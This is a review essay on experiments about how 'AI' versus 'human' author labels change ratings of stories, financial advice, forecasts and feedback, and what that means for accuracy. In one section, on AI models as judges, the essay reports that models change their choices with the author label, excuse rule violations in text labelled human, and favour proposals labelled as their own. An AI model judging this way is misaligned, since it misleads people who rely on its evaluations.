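*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*) provides the largest body of evidence on creative writing. It reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants usually read a poem or story by ChatGPT, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a person. Ratings were lower under the AI label, by an average of 6.2% according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works.

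*Art-ificial Intelligence*, an early preprint by the same researchers (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), reported that disclosing AI use had no meaningful effect on evaluations of creative or descriptive writing. The later series, which did find an effect, is far larger and deserves more weight, but a small effect can easily go undetected in a few experiments.

Most of the later experiments tested what might make the penalty larger or smaller. The researchers compared first-person with third-person writing, poems with prose, and human characters with animals, aliens and robots. They asked some participants to judge artistry and others to judge objective quality, and had some first read an article about AI's impressive abilities. None of this changed the penalty consistently. In one experiment, giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture seemed to increase the penalty, but two follow-up experiments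 did not reproduce this.

The text was the same under both labels, so poor AI writing cannot explain the penalty. But readers might penalise the AI label only on prose like ChatGPT's. To test this, the researchers used five stories by winners of a writing competition in the last experiment, and 1,572 participants read one each. The AI label lowered the stories' appeal by 0.39 points, and a label saying a person had written the story with AI lowered it by the same amount.

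These experiments compared an AI label with a human label and had no unlabelled condition, so despite the paper's title, they do not show that the gap is a penalty for AI text rather than a bonus for human text. In most of them, the human author was described only as "a participant in a prior study", which gave readers little reason to expect great skill. Respect for expertise therefore can't account for much of the gap here, though it may have helped the consultants in Zhang and Gosline's study.

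There is less evidence that the label changes what readers do. In one experiment, 864 people could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another sample, and the AI label made no reliable difference to how many did. This was a single test with a very small stake, and the label's effect on ratings was also inconsistent.

Jokes may be an exception to the general pattern. In *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression*, participants rated human-written jokes almost the same whether they were labelled as human or AI, with ratings differing by about 0.05 standard deviations. The statistical analysis favoured no difference over a real one by about seven to one. Readers can judge a joke by their immediate reaction to it, so the label may affect their ratings less.

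### Does the penalty come from lower estimates of effort?

*Beauty Is Human* (2026), which focuses on images, reviews several possible explanations for why people value human work more: the effort behind it, its authentic connection to a maker, and the experience and agency people attribute to a human mind. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, perceived authenticity best explained the gap in ratings. Readers found AI-labelled writing less authentic, and once the researchers accounted for this, the label had no reliable negative effect on ratings.

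A June 2026 experiment, Todasco and Cesare's *Know Your Author*, tested the effort explanation with two stories of about 200 words by the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each of the 254 participants in the main analysis read one story. The author line named either "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" or "Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing", or was missing. Participants rated how creative, original and enjoyable the story was, said whether they would recommend it, and estimated how long the author had spent writing and refining it.

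Readers' time estimates depended heavily on the label. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few enormous guesses, was 148 minutes under the human label, 75 minutes with no label and 6 minutes under the AI label. The unlabelled figure is about what one would expect if nearly four in five readers imagined a human author, the rest imagined an AI, and nothing else affected their estimates.

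Averaged across the four questions, ratings were 4.72 under the human label, 4.52 under the AI label and 4.37 with no label, but none of the differences was statistically reliable. If the differences were real, they would suggest that readers mark human text up and don't mark AI text down. But the unlabelled condition had no author line, so naming any author may have raised the ratings.

This experiment is consistent with the larger series. The average was 0.20 points (about 4%) lower under the AI label than under the human label, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.64 points lower to 0.24 points higher. A 6.2% fall would be about 0.29 points, well inside that range. With about 80 readers for each label, the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably.

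On the effort account, readers use effort as a clue to quality. An AI label suggests that the story took minutes to write, so they think less of it. In support of this account, participants who gave longer time estimates enjoyed the story more, including within the AI-label group (a correlation of 0.37). Todasco and Cesare estimated that, by lowering the time estimates, the AI label reduced enjoyment of one story, *The Endless Summer*, by about one point on the 7-point scale.

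But readers enjoyed that story about as much under the AI label (4.88) as under the human label (4.79). To fit this result, the statistical model has to include a separate 1.1-point benefit from the AI label, which almost exactly cancels the loss from lower perceived effort. It is hard to think what such a large benefit could be. A simpler explanation is that people who enjoy a story assume it took longer to write. Time estimates and enjoyment would then be correlated within each group even if lowering the estimates had no effect on enjoyment.

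Raj and colleagues' data have the same problem. In one of their experiments, accounting for perceived effort turned the AI label's effect from negative to positive. Their authenticity result has a similar weakness, because readers who like a story may also call it authentic. To test either account properly, researchers would have to vary the supposed effort or authenticity, for example by telling some readers that the author spent ten minutes on a story and others that it took ten hours. Todasco and Cesare recommend such an experiment for effort.

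Average ratings can also hide differences between readers. In the same experiment, people with negative attitudes to AI were less willing to recommend the story under the AI label than under the human label, while people with very positive attitudes showed no difference. The average effect of a label therefore depends on the audience, and novelists might respond to the same story quite differently from software engineers.

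### AI models as judges

Labels can also affect the judgments of AI models, which researchers and companies use to evaluate writing, for example to grade essays or compare the output of other models. Haverals and Martin gave 13 AI models the same pairs of passages as their human participants. The models chose the AI passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with true labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. The 34.3-point shift between true and swapped labels was 2.5 times the shift among people, and every model showed a larger effect than people did. The pattern persisted when the labels read "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human".

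A second experiment used passages by 14 models, and the same 14 models judged them. The shift was 25.8 points, so it did not depend on GPT-4's writing. Swapping the labels reversed the judge's choice in about a third of cases.

The models' explanations changed along with their choices. One exercise was to retell the anecdote in Cockney dialect. With true labels, one model praised the human version for its "extensive phonetic representation". With the labels swapped, another called the same version "nearly incomprehensible". The models chose the AI version 23% of the time when it was labeled as AI and 90% when it was labeled as human.

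The contrast between models and people was sharper in an exercise that required avoiding the letter "e". GPT-4's version contained the letter nine times. AI judges chose this faulty version 29% of the time under its true label and 64% under a human label. People chose it less often under a human label, 18% of the time compared with 39% under its true label, although only about 30 people saw each version of the labels. The human readers seem to have applied the rule, while the models often excused or overlooked the errors.

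The models wrote their explanations after choosing, so the explanations may not reveal why they chose what they did. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models picked up a cultural bias against AI writing from their training text, and that training on human preferences may have taught them to defer to humans, but the experiments don't test either idea. Haverals and Martin ran the experiments in 2025 on models that are now several generations old, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in current models.

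AI judges also respond to labels that name a particular AI. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models scored research proposals with and without author labels. Compared with its scores for unlabelled proposals, Mistral Large 3 scored proposals 0.08 points higher when they were labelled as its own and 0.27 points lower when they were labelled as another model's. In a further test, labels changed the scores of identical proposals, but the true author made no significant difference. The same label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility.

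However, AI judges do not always prefer human labels, and their response can depend on which person the label describes. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. All four agreed less with statements when they were attributed to "a person from China" than when they were attributed to "a person", and one model's agreement fell by about six points compared with no label.

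With numerical forecasts, the preference for human sources can reverse. In *Human aversion*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had GPT-4 combine two predictions and measured how close the result was to each. GPT-4 gave a prediction labelled as human about 1.5 percentage points less weight than one from an unnamed source, while a machine-learning label made almost no difference. The effect is very small, but it resembles the pattern in people, who often favour algorithms for numerical estimates and humans for creative work. The paper also reports that GPT-4 reduced the weight of a prediction more for human errors than for algorithmic ones. Its regression results don't clearly support that, because the weight lost per unit of error was slightly greater under the machine-learning label.

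## How much does an expert label add, and how much should it?

People follow advice more closely when they hear that the advisor is good. A meta-analysis of judge-advisor experiments, all of them older than today's chatbots, combined 346 effects from 17,296 people. On average, participants moved 39% of the way towards the advice. The figure was 48% when the description of the advisor suggested high quality (such as "expert"), 37% when it was neutral, and 32% when it suggested low quality (such as "novice").

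Describing an advisor as an expert therefore seems to add about 11 percentage points to the weight people give the advice, compared with a neutral description, but that estimate may be too high. Experiments with striking results are more likely to be published, and when the researchers used a standard method to fill in results that seemed to be missing, the weights fell to 41% for high-quality advisors and 36% for neutral ones. A second test showed no significant sign of missing results in either group, so the correction may be too strong. The difference between neutral and low-quality advisors is also uncertain. It was statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.037), but the researchers treat the two weights as equal in their discussion.

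The kind of question made a clear difference only when people knew nothing useful about the advisor. They then moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on uncertain or subjective ones, such as the future price of a share.

These results bear on AI labels because readers take both "expert" and "AI" as claims about quality. Readers who see "written by a certified financial planner" learn that the author has professional training, but with "written by AI" they have to guess how good the AI is. That would explain why the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues found that people preferred human experts to AI but had no preference, on average, between AI and non-experts.

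### Financial advice with style and label varied separately

Experts and AI models tend to write differently, so readers may respond to a text's style as well as its label. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) varied style and label separately in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*. Their *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) reports further analyses of what is almost certainly the same experiment, since both papers describe 285 American adults, the same eight scenarios and the same three labelling groups. The two papers should therefore count as one body of evidence.

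Each scenario described someone making a financial decision, such as how to pay off credit card debt or whether to hold on to a large stake in one company. ChatGPT wrote a neutral, analytical answer. The researchers then rewrote it by hand in two other styles, keeping the facts, figures, main reasoning and recommendation the same. One version was measured and based on principles, like a financial planner's advice. The other was chatty, like a post on an online forum, with personal experience and rules of thumb. Three people who did not know the intended styles identified them correctly in 92% of their judgments. The three also noticed possibly important extra information in five of the eight scenarios, mostly in the forum versions.

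Each participant read four pieces of advice and rated them on ten scales, including clarity, risk of financial harm, overall quality, trust and willingness to follow the advice. One group saw correct labels, one saw false labels and one saw none.

Without labels, expert-style advice scored higher than AI-style advice on eight of the ten measures, by 0.27 to 0.60 standard deviations. The largest difference was in how well the advice seemed to fit the person's situation. The two exceptions were how well the advice acknowledged risks and how knowledgeable its source seemed. Participants also ranked all three styles side by side for a new scenario. Among those who saw no labels, 48% put the expert style first, 32% the forum style and 21% the AI style.

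This is a preference for a writing style, since no financial planner wrote any of the advice. ChatGPT produced the AI style when prompted to act as a "neutral AI financial assistant". A different prompt could have produced the planner's style, so human experts can't count on keeping this advantage.

Correct labels did not reliably change the expert style's lead over the AI style on any measure. AI-style advice falsely labeled as coming from a planner or a forum scored 0.42 standard deviations higher on both fit and overall quality than unlabeled AI-style advice. For the planner label alone, the gain was 0.47 standard deviations on both measures.

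Kapadia and colleagues present the figure of 0.47 as a description of their data and warn against treating it as confirmed evidence of cause and effect. It is also imprecise, because the false-label group had 93 members and only about half of them would have rated AI-style advice under the planner label. With groups of about 46 and 92 people, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. The figure is probably an overestimate, because it is among the largest of many comparisons.

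The second paper gives a steadier estimate because it averages each label's effect over all three writing styles. The table shows how much each label changed two judgments, in standard deviations, compared with no label.

| Label | How knowledgeable the source seemed | How clear and relevant the advice seemed |
|---|---|---|
| AI financial assistant | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| Online community | +0.09 | +0.17 |
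| Certified financial planner | +0.23 | +0.19 |

Only the planner label's two effects were statistically significant. That label also raised ratings of overall quality by 0.25 and willingness to follow the advice by 0.21. By comparison, high stakes changed participants' concern about harmful or misleading advice by 0.44.

Even these modest gains may not all come from expertise. The online community label raised willingness to follow the advice by 0.19, almost as much as the planner label, although few people would regard an anonymous forum as an expert. People may prefer advice with any named source, or the 92 people who saw no labels may have happened to be harsher raters, which would make every label look helpful. The planner label stands out clearly only for perceived knowledge, where expert-style writing alone made no reliable difference.

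The two papers also differ on whether labels matter more for some styles than for others. The first suggests that relabelling affects AI-style advice most, and that an AI label makes readers pay closer attention to how advice is written. In the second, Kapadia and colleagues found no evidence on any of seven outcomes that the effect of a label depended on the style. I would therefore be cautious about concluding that an AI label makes readers more careful.

 

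All of these outcomes are ratings and stated intentions. Participants had no money at stake and were judging advice to a fictional person.

### A company's AI, a personal AI and a human expert

Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game measured how people used advice. As part of a university course, 69 players acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They saw advice attributed to a company's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers had set every number in advance, so none of the advice came from an AI or an expert.

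| Source named | Weight fitted across all players | 95% interval | Average of individual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's AI | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.71 | 0.44 |

The company's AI ranks first by fitted weight but last by the average of the individual weights. The rankings differ because the fitted weight depends mostly on cases where the advice was far from the player's first estimate. Suppose a player moves 2 units towards advice that is 10 away, then 70 units towards advice that is 100 away. The individual weights are 0.2 and 0.7, which average 0.45. The single weight that minimises the squared errors across both moves is about 0.70.

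Neither column isolates the effect of the label. Each source appeared in only two rounds, always in the same order and with different forecasting tasks, so a difference between sources could come from the tasks. The intervals also overlap widely. The game shows that people can give substantial weight to advice attributed to AI, but it provides no evidence that they gave more weight to advice from a human because the label said "expert".

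Players also had to decide whether to get advice at all. In some rounds, they could see the personal AI's forecast only by typing a code within a few seconds. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% of rounds with a ten-character code, although the tasks changed along with the codes. Twenty of the 69 players obtained it in none of these rounds. A measure of weight doesn't capture this, because it covers only advice that people have seen.

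### The most accurate weight

None of these results shows whether people gave the advice too much weight or too little. That depends on how accurate the advisor is compared with the person being advised. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the best weight for a simple case in which both people's estimates are unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average) and their errors are independent (knowing one person's error doesn't help predict the other's).

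Let w be the weight of advice. The final estimate is then (1 − w) times the person's own estimate plus w times the advice, and its error is the same mixture of the two errors. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, measures how large errors tend to be. For independent errors, the variance of the mixture is:

final error variance = (1 − w)² × own error variance + w² × advisor's error variance

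Raising w reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest where the two changes balance, which happens when (1 − w) × own error variance equals w × advisor's error variance. Solving for w gives:

best weight = own error variance / (own error variance + advisor's error variance)

Suppose the standard deviation of a person's errors is 20 and the advisor's is 10. The variances are 400 and 100, so the best weight on the advice is 400/500, or 0.8. The final estimate then has an error variance of 80 and a standard deviation of 8.9, which is better than the advisor's 10 because the person's weaker estimate still adds some independent information. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5.

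The next table applies the average weights from the meta-analysis to a person whose own errors have a standard deviation of 20. It gives the standard deviation of the final error for three advisors.

| Weight given to the advice | Advisor's error 10 | Advisor's error 20 | Advisor's error 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (described as low quality) | 14.0 | 15.0 | 18.7 |
| 0.37 (neutral) | 13.1 | 14.6 | 19.4 |
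| 0.48 (described as high quality) | 11.5 | 14.2 | 21.8 |
| Best possible weight | 8.9 (at 0.80) | 14.1 (at 0.50) | 17.9 (at 0.20) |

If the advisor is as accurate as the person, the choice among these weights hardly matters. Even the weight people usually give to experts is too low for a much better advisor, but for a much worse one it is so high that the person would have done better to ignore the advice. In general, advice improves accuracy as long as its weight is less than twice the best weight. The best weight for the worst advisor in the table is 0.2, so any weight above 0.4 reduces accuracy.

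People rarely know these error sizes, and Bednarik and Schultze examine what happens when they misjudge them. Suppose someone thinks the ratio of the two error variances is three times more favourable to them than it is. If the advisor is equally accurate, they give the advice a weight of 0.25 and end with an error of 15.8, compared with 14.1 from averaging the two estimates. If the advisor's error is 10, the same misjudgment gives a weight of 0.57 and an error of 10.3, lower than the 11.2 from averaging. Averaging is therefore safer when differences in ability are small or hard to see, but when the differences are large, even a rough idea of who is better is worth using.

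The formula also assumes that the advisor is unbiased. If an advisor's estimates tend to be too high, perhaps because the advisor is selling something, the error variance must include the square of that bias. An advisor with a standard deviation of 10 whose estimates are on average 15 too high should get a weight of about 0.55 instead of 0.8.

Shared errors matter too, for example when a person and an AI model have both relied on the same mistaken article. In the example with errors of 20 and 10, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors would raise the best weight on the advice from 0.8 to 1, so the person's own estimate would add nothing useful. For equally accurate sources, the best weight would stay at 0.5, but combining the estimates would help less.

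Much advice cannot be averaged. A person can't go halfway between accepting a job and declining it, and has to choose whose judgment to follow, as Dietvorst's participants did.

### When discounting by source is reasonable

Algorithm aversion is sometimes reasonable. Suppose that, for some task, the standard deviation of errors is 10 for human experts, 15 for an AI model, and 20 for the person receiving advice. That person should give the experts' advice a weight of 0.8 and the model's a weight of 0.64. The label is useful here because it helps the person predict how accurate the advice will be.

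When an experiment shows identical advice under different labels, the label is no guide to the advice's quality, so any difference in weight makes at least one group less accurate than it could be. Participants usually do not know the advice is identical and may be applying a rule that works well outside the laboratory. A label effect therefore does not by itself show that people are irrational.

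A discount raises error more when people already give good advice too little weight, because the extra error variance grows with the square of the distance from the best weight. In Logg's weight-guessing task, people gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 under one label and 0.30 under the other. If the best weight were 0.8, as in the example above, that drop of 0.15 would raise the final error from 11.9 to 14.3. The same drop from 0.80 to 0.65 would raise it only from 8.9 to 9.6.

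Discounting advice reduces accuracy most when the source is much more accurate than the person. If 314 people make equally accurate, independent estimates, their average has 1/314 the error variance of one person's estimate, and the best weight on it is almost 1. That is why Logg's participants should have moved nearly all the way towards the algorithm that drew on 314 people's estimates, and why the national security professionals who gave algorithmic advice little weight lost accuracy. Giving advice too much weight can do as much harm, for example when a patient trusts a wrong medical answer.

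### Why "AI" says little about quality

A source label is a useful guide to accuracy only if the sources that share it are similar, and AI models currently differ too much for that. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business, and lets models decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. It was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

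A model with a high hallucination rate can still answer many questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5.1, was right on 68% of the questions, but its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was only 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Leaving aside partial answers, a person who received an answer from Fable 5.1 had about a one in four chance of being misled, compared with about one in fourteen for Carbon.

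Reputations also go out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. (These figures come from an earlier version of the test, so they can't be compared with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.) Someone who learned to distrust the older model's answers would have had to revise that judgment after one release.

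Hallucination rates can't be put into the formula for the best weight because they aren't error variances, but an invented example shows how a vague label can increase error. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 10 for half of all AI advisors, 40 for the other half, and 20 for the person. If the label is only "AI", the best single weight on the advice is 0.32, and the final error averages 16.5. If the person knows which kind of advisor it is, the best weights are 0.8 for the more accurate kind and 0.2 for the other, and the error falls to 14.1.

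In this example, a weight of 0.32 is a sensible response to the word "AI", even though half the advisors deserve far more. People in the meta-analysis gave the same average weight to advisors described as low in quality. Advisors labeled "expert" can also differ widely, but a professional qualification at least sets a minimum standard. An AI model's name and version would be more informative than "AI", and its record on similar questions would be better still.

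## Does the label change what people do with feedback on their own work?

Acting on feedback about an essay or a computer program takes more work than revising a number in a forecast, so a label can matter at several points. If a student reads the comment "Your second paragraph needs evidence," the label may affect how useful the student finds it, how long they spend revising the essay, and whether they add the evidence. That last outcome is uptake, meaning how far people act on feedback.

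Most researchers have measured only how useful or trustworthy people find the feedback. They have found fairly consistently that people rate feedback higher when they think a person wrote it. There is less evidence on how much effort people make and whether they use the feedback, and most of it shows no reliable effect of the label.

### How students and teachers rate labelled feedback

In *AI or Human?* (Nazaretsky, Mejia and colleagues, 2024), 457 university students evaluated feedback by people and by AI, first without knowing the source and again after learning it. Once they knew, they rated the AI feedback lower and preferred the human feedback more strongly. The pattern was similar across academic levels, genders and fields of study. *Who Gives Feedback Matters* (Nazaretsky, Mejia-Domenzain and Swamy, 2025), an extended version of the research with 472 students, also found that students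 considered AI a less credible provider of feedback. Many students explained that AI "doesn't know me as a person", according to *Students seem to prefer teacher feedback over AI feedback*, a report by EPFL, the Swiss university where the researchers worked.

Because each student rated the same feedback twice, differences between students can't explain the change. But people who rate a text again after learning one new fact about it can easily guess what the researchers are looking for, and may adjust their answers to fit.

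Mertens and colleagues (2025) randomly labelled AI-written feedback as coming from a teacher or from AI. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) reports that 73% of the teachers in that experiment preferred the message labelled as a teacher's, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the label made no difference. The teachers also rated feedback with an AI label as less credible, useful and fair, even after an explanation of how an AI model produces its output. Because they had to choose one message, the 73% may have preferred it only slightly. Students might also respond differently, since teachers give feedback as part of their job.

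In *GenAI or Teacher?*, 73 university students gave AI and teacher feedback similar ratings before they knew the source. After learning it, they rated the AI feedback lower and the teacher feedback higher. For advertising copy, Zhang and Gosline reported a bonus for the human label but no penalty for the AI label.

Students can still tell better feedback from worse when it is labelled as AI. *Quality counts?* (Ruwe and Kuklick, 2026) found that 173 students trusted the provider less under an AI label but rated better feedback higher under either label. *Can students judge like experts?* (Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser, 2026) found that students' ratings were more closely related to how credible they found the provider than to quality as judged by experts. The two results are compatible, because students can notice quality and still give it less weight than experts do. Some students may also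 have found a provider credible because they liked its feedback.

People may rate feedback labeled as human more highly because they value the effort they think someone put into it. In *Human-Labeled Feedback Signals More Investment*, 282 American college students read the same feedback under a randomly chosen label. Under the human label, they found it more useful, more relevant to them and easier to act on, and they thought the provider had invested more in it. Perceived investment statistically accounted for the differences in usefulness and ease of acting on the feedback, but beliefs about AI's competence did not. As with the effort explanation for stories, people may also assume that someone put effort into a comment because they find it useful.

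The same students could then revise their work. Despite the difference in ratings, the label had no significant effect on how much they engaged with the revision.

### Do learners work harder for a human?

In a small experiment, learners who thought their feedback came from an AI made significantly more revisions than those who thought it came from an experienced teacher (p = 0.017), especially replacements of words or phrases. The 52 participants in *Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback* were advanced learners of Chinese, and all received identical AI-written feedback on an essay. Those who thought a teacher wrote it rated it higher on all seven scales, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Those who thought it came from an AI may have felt freer to experiment because no teacher was judging them. The extra revisions did not necessarily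 improve the essays, and with about 26 people in each group the result could easily fail to replicate.

Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, measured effort in much more detail. They recruited 150 adults online, all beginners or near-beginners at programming, for a tutorial on making pictures and interactive graphics with code, and analyzed the 148 who submitted code. After each of the tutorial's four modules, participants submitted their code and received technical feedback on how it worked and creative feedback on the design. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the feedback from the same instructions, tailoring it to each person's code.

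The human label in this experiment was always false. Participants in that group thought a teaching assistant was reviewing their work, and the researchers told them the truth only at the end.

The experiment also separated the effect of the label from the effect of the delay, since AI feedback normally arrives at once and human feedback later. One group received feedback labelled as AI after 5 seconds, a second received feedback with the same label after 60 seconds, and a third received feedback labelled as human after 60 seconds. Morris and Maes had noticed the timing problem in a 25-person pilot study. This is probably the earlier work that Glessmer (2026) describes, in which students spent about twice as long improving their code when they thought the feedback came from a teaching assistant.

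Of the 50 people in the human-label group, 27 believed the label or were unsure about it, and 23 (46%) did not believe it. The table gives differences in Cohen's d. The first two columns compare these two subgroups, in that order, with the group that waited equally long for feedback labelled as AI. The third column is a rough estimate for all 50 people, the average of the first two weighted by subgroup size. The last column compares the two AI-label groups.

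| | Believed the human label | Disbelieved it | Everyone who saw it (estimate) | 60-second delay instead of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on task | +0.61 | −0.70 | 0.0 | +0.18 |
| Length of code | +0.33 | −0.82 | −0.2 | +0.43 |
| Complexity of code | +0.22 | −0.77 | −0.2 | +0.55 |

Believers spent an average of 948 seconds on each module, compared with 741 in the AI-label group with the same delay. This difference is the main evidence that people work harder for a human, and its p-value is 0.013. Morris and Maes had planned to test five measures of behaviour. If the measures were independent and the label had no effect, five tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 would have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. They therefore divided the threshold by five, to 0.01, which the p-value slightly exceeds. This correction is somewhat too strict because measures such as time on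 task and time with the tutorial window active overlap heavily. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.1.

Only one result from these planned comparisons passed the threshold. People who waited 60 seconds for feedback labelled as AI wrote more complex programs than those who waited 5 seconds (p = 0.008), perhaps because the pause gave them time to think. A researcher who compared instant AI feedback with slower human feedback might have wrongly credited that improvement to the human.

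Morris and Maes also found no significant difference in how helpful people rated the feedback, but this is weak evidence for the gap they infer between ratings and behaviour. Believers rated the feedback 4.44 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.21 in the AI-label group with the same delay. The reported p-value of 0.155 implies an effect size (d) of about 0.34, similar to that for code length. With so few people, the study could easily have missed an effect on ratings.

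### What happens when people don't believe a human label?

Disbelievers wrote shorter and simpler programs than people who knew that an AI had written their feedback, and spent less time on them. About 26% of disbelievers said they had skimmed the feedback, compared with 7–10% in the other groups. Morris and Maes suggest that people who suspect a deception lose interest in the task, while an honest AI label gives them no reason to feel deceived.

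That may be right, but the researchers randomly assigned only the labels, not whether people believed them. For their main comparison, they removed the 23 people in the human-label group who disbelieved the label, but they could not remove the people in the AI-label group who would have disbelieved a human label. If diligent people are more likely to believe a human label, those who believe it will work longer even if the label has no effect.

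The published figures allow a rough comparison that includes everyone. If times varied about equally within each group, the effect sizes imply that disbelievers spent about 510 seconds on each module. The average for all 50 people who saw the human label would then be about 747 seconds, almost the same as the 741 seconds in the AI-label group.

This has two possible explanations. The human label may have led believers to spend about 200 seconds more and disbelievers about 230 seconds less, so that the two effects cancelled out. Or the label may have had no effect on time, and people who were going to work hard anyway were more likely to believe it. The second explanation is simpler, because it doesn't require two large effects that happen to balance.

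Morris and Maes found no reliable difference between believers and disbelievers in coding experience, use of AI, opinions of AI or teaching assistants, age or sex. This is some evidence against the second explanation, but with groups of only 27 and 23 people, the study would more likely than not have missed a true difference of half a standard deviation. These measures also don't capture diligence or patience.

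Participants' own accounts don't settle the matter. Believers agreed more strongly than disbelievers that they would have worked as hard without a reviewer (4.11 versus 3.04 out of 5). Morris and Maes take this as a sign that a believable human presence strengthens people's own interest in the task, but naturally hard-working people would give the same answer. Believers did not feel more watched or judged than anyone else, which counts against the idea that people work harder for a human because they feel observed.

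The researchers asked participants at the end of the session who they believed had written the feedback, so how the session went may also have influenced their answers. Someone who enjoyed the tutorial might have been more willing to believe a human wrote it. The feedback also varied with the code, so people who submitted very little may have received comments that sounded more automatic.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by randomly varying how believable the human label is. For example, some learners might see a video of the teaching assistant and others only the words "teaching assistant". Morris and Maes recommend this kind of experiment, and they expect more people to believe the label in classrooms, where students know their instructors.

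Disbelief was much more common than in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment on policy messages, where 89.3% of people believed a false human label. Morris and Maes suggest that online participants know a lot about AI, and that survey questions about AI one or two days earlier may have raised suspicion. Participants may also have doubted that a teaching assistant would review their code within a minute, four times in a row.

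Morris and Maes conclude that an honest AI label is the safer choice where people would doubt a human one. Across the whole group, the false human label brought no clear benefit on average, which supports this advice even if disbelief itself does no harm. Morris and Maes also warn that students may react badly if they suspect an instructor's feedback came from an AI, but they did not test this.

### Do people make the suggested changes?

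Jacobsen and colleagues directly measured uptake of feedback. They had 273 trainee teachers at a German university read a learning goal for a mathematics lesson on right-angled triangles and Pythagoras's theorem. The goal contained three deliberate mistakes, including combining several goals in a single sentence.

Each trainee then read one of 30 feedback messages about the goal, chosen at random. Ten experts, such as professors of education and teachers, had each written one message, and so had ten students near the end of the same kind of degree. ChatGPT-4 had written the other ten. All 30 were written from the same instructions. The trainees guessed whether an expert, a peer or an AI had written the message, rated it, and rewrote the learning goal.

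Participants were poor at guessing who had written the messages. They correctly identified 46% of the peer messages, 40% of the expert messages and 36% of the AI messages, when random guessing would give 33%. They tended to attribute longer messages to experts.

The table shows average usefulness ratings on a scale from 1 to 10, grouped first by true source and then by believed source. The last column shows how many mistakes the trainees corrected out of those identified in the feedback.

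| | Usefulness, by true source | Usefulness, by believed source | Uptake, by true source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 7.52 | 5.87 | 52% |
| Expert | 7.24 | 7.91 | 45% |
| Peer | 5.98 | 7.00 | 42% |

Trainees gave the highest ratings to feedback that came from an AI, but the lowest to feedback they thought came from an AI. Belief about the source also mattered among the 85 people who read messages by ChatGPT. After accounting for message quality, those who thought a peer had written the message rated it 1.22 points more useful than those who correctly identified the AI (p = 0.015). Those who thought an expert had written it rated it 1.00 point higher than those who identified the AI, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). The trainees therefore seem to have cared more about whether the author was human than about the author's expertise.

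The trainees formed their own beliefs about who wrote each message, so those beliefs were not randomly assigned. Someone who liked a message may have concluded that a person wrote it. Comparing only the ChatGPT messages makes the texts more alike, but it can't show whether believing a person wrote a message raised its rating or liking the message led to that belief.

Jacobsen and colleagues scored each feedback message on nine features, such as whether it explained its suggestions. Trainees were more likely to make the changes suggested in messages that scored higher (p = 0.001). The true source, whether trainees had identified it correctly, and how highly they rated the message made no significant difference.

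A further analysis suggests why ratings and uptake can differ. Messages with a more positive tone received higher ratings, but tone was not associated with uptake. Messages with better instructional content received higher ratings and led people to make more of the suggested changes. Jacobsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Weidlich and colleagues with a similar result, in which ratings were associated with tone and the quality of revisions with specific guidance.

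This is useful evidence that people use good feedback, but weaker evidence that who they believe wrote it has no effect on whether they use it. The analysis of feedback use covered only 160 of the 273 trainees. It also recorded only whether each guess about the source was right, not which source the trainee guessed. A trainee who mistook an expert's message for a peer's therefore counted the same as one who mistook it for an AI's.

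The instructions may also have hidden an effect of the label. Jacobsen and colleagues told the trainees to implement the suggestions in the feedback and not their own ideas. Ordinarily, people can ignore feedback they distrust, so a label could have more influence on what they do. The trainees were also revising a goal that someone else had written, so they had less reason to feel hurt or defensive.

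The true p-value for the quality result is probably higher than 0.001. The study used only 30 messages, and the analysis appears to treat each trainee as separate evidence about quality, even though several trainees read each message.

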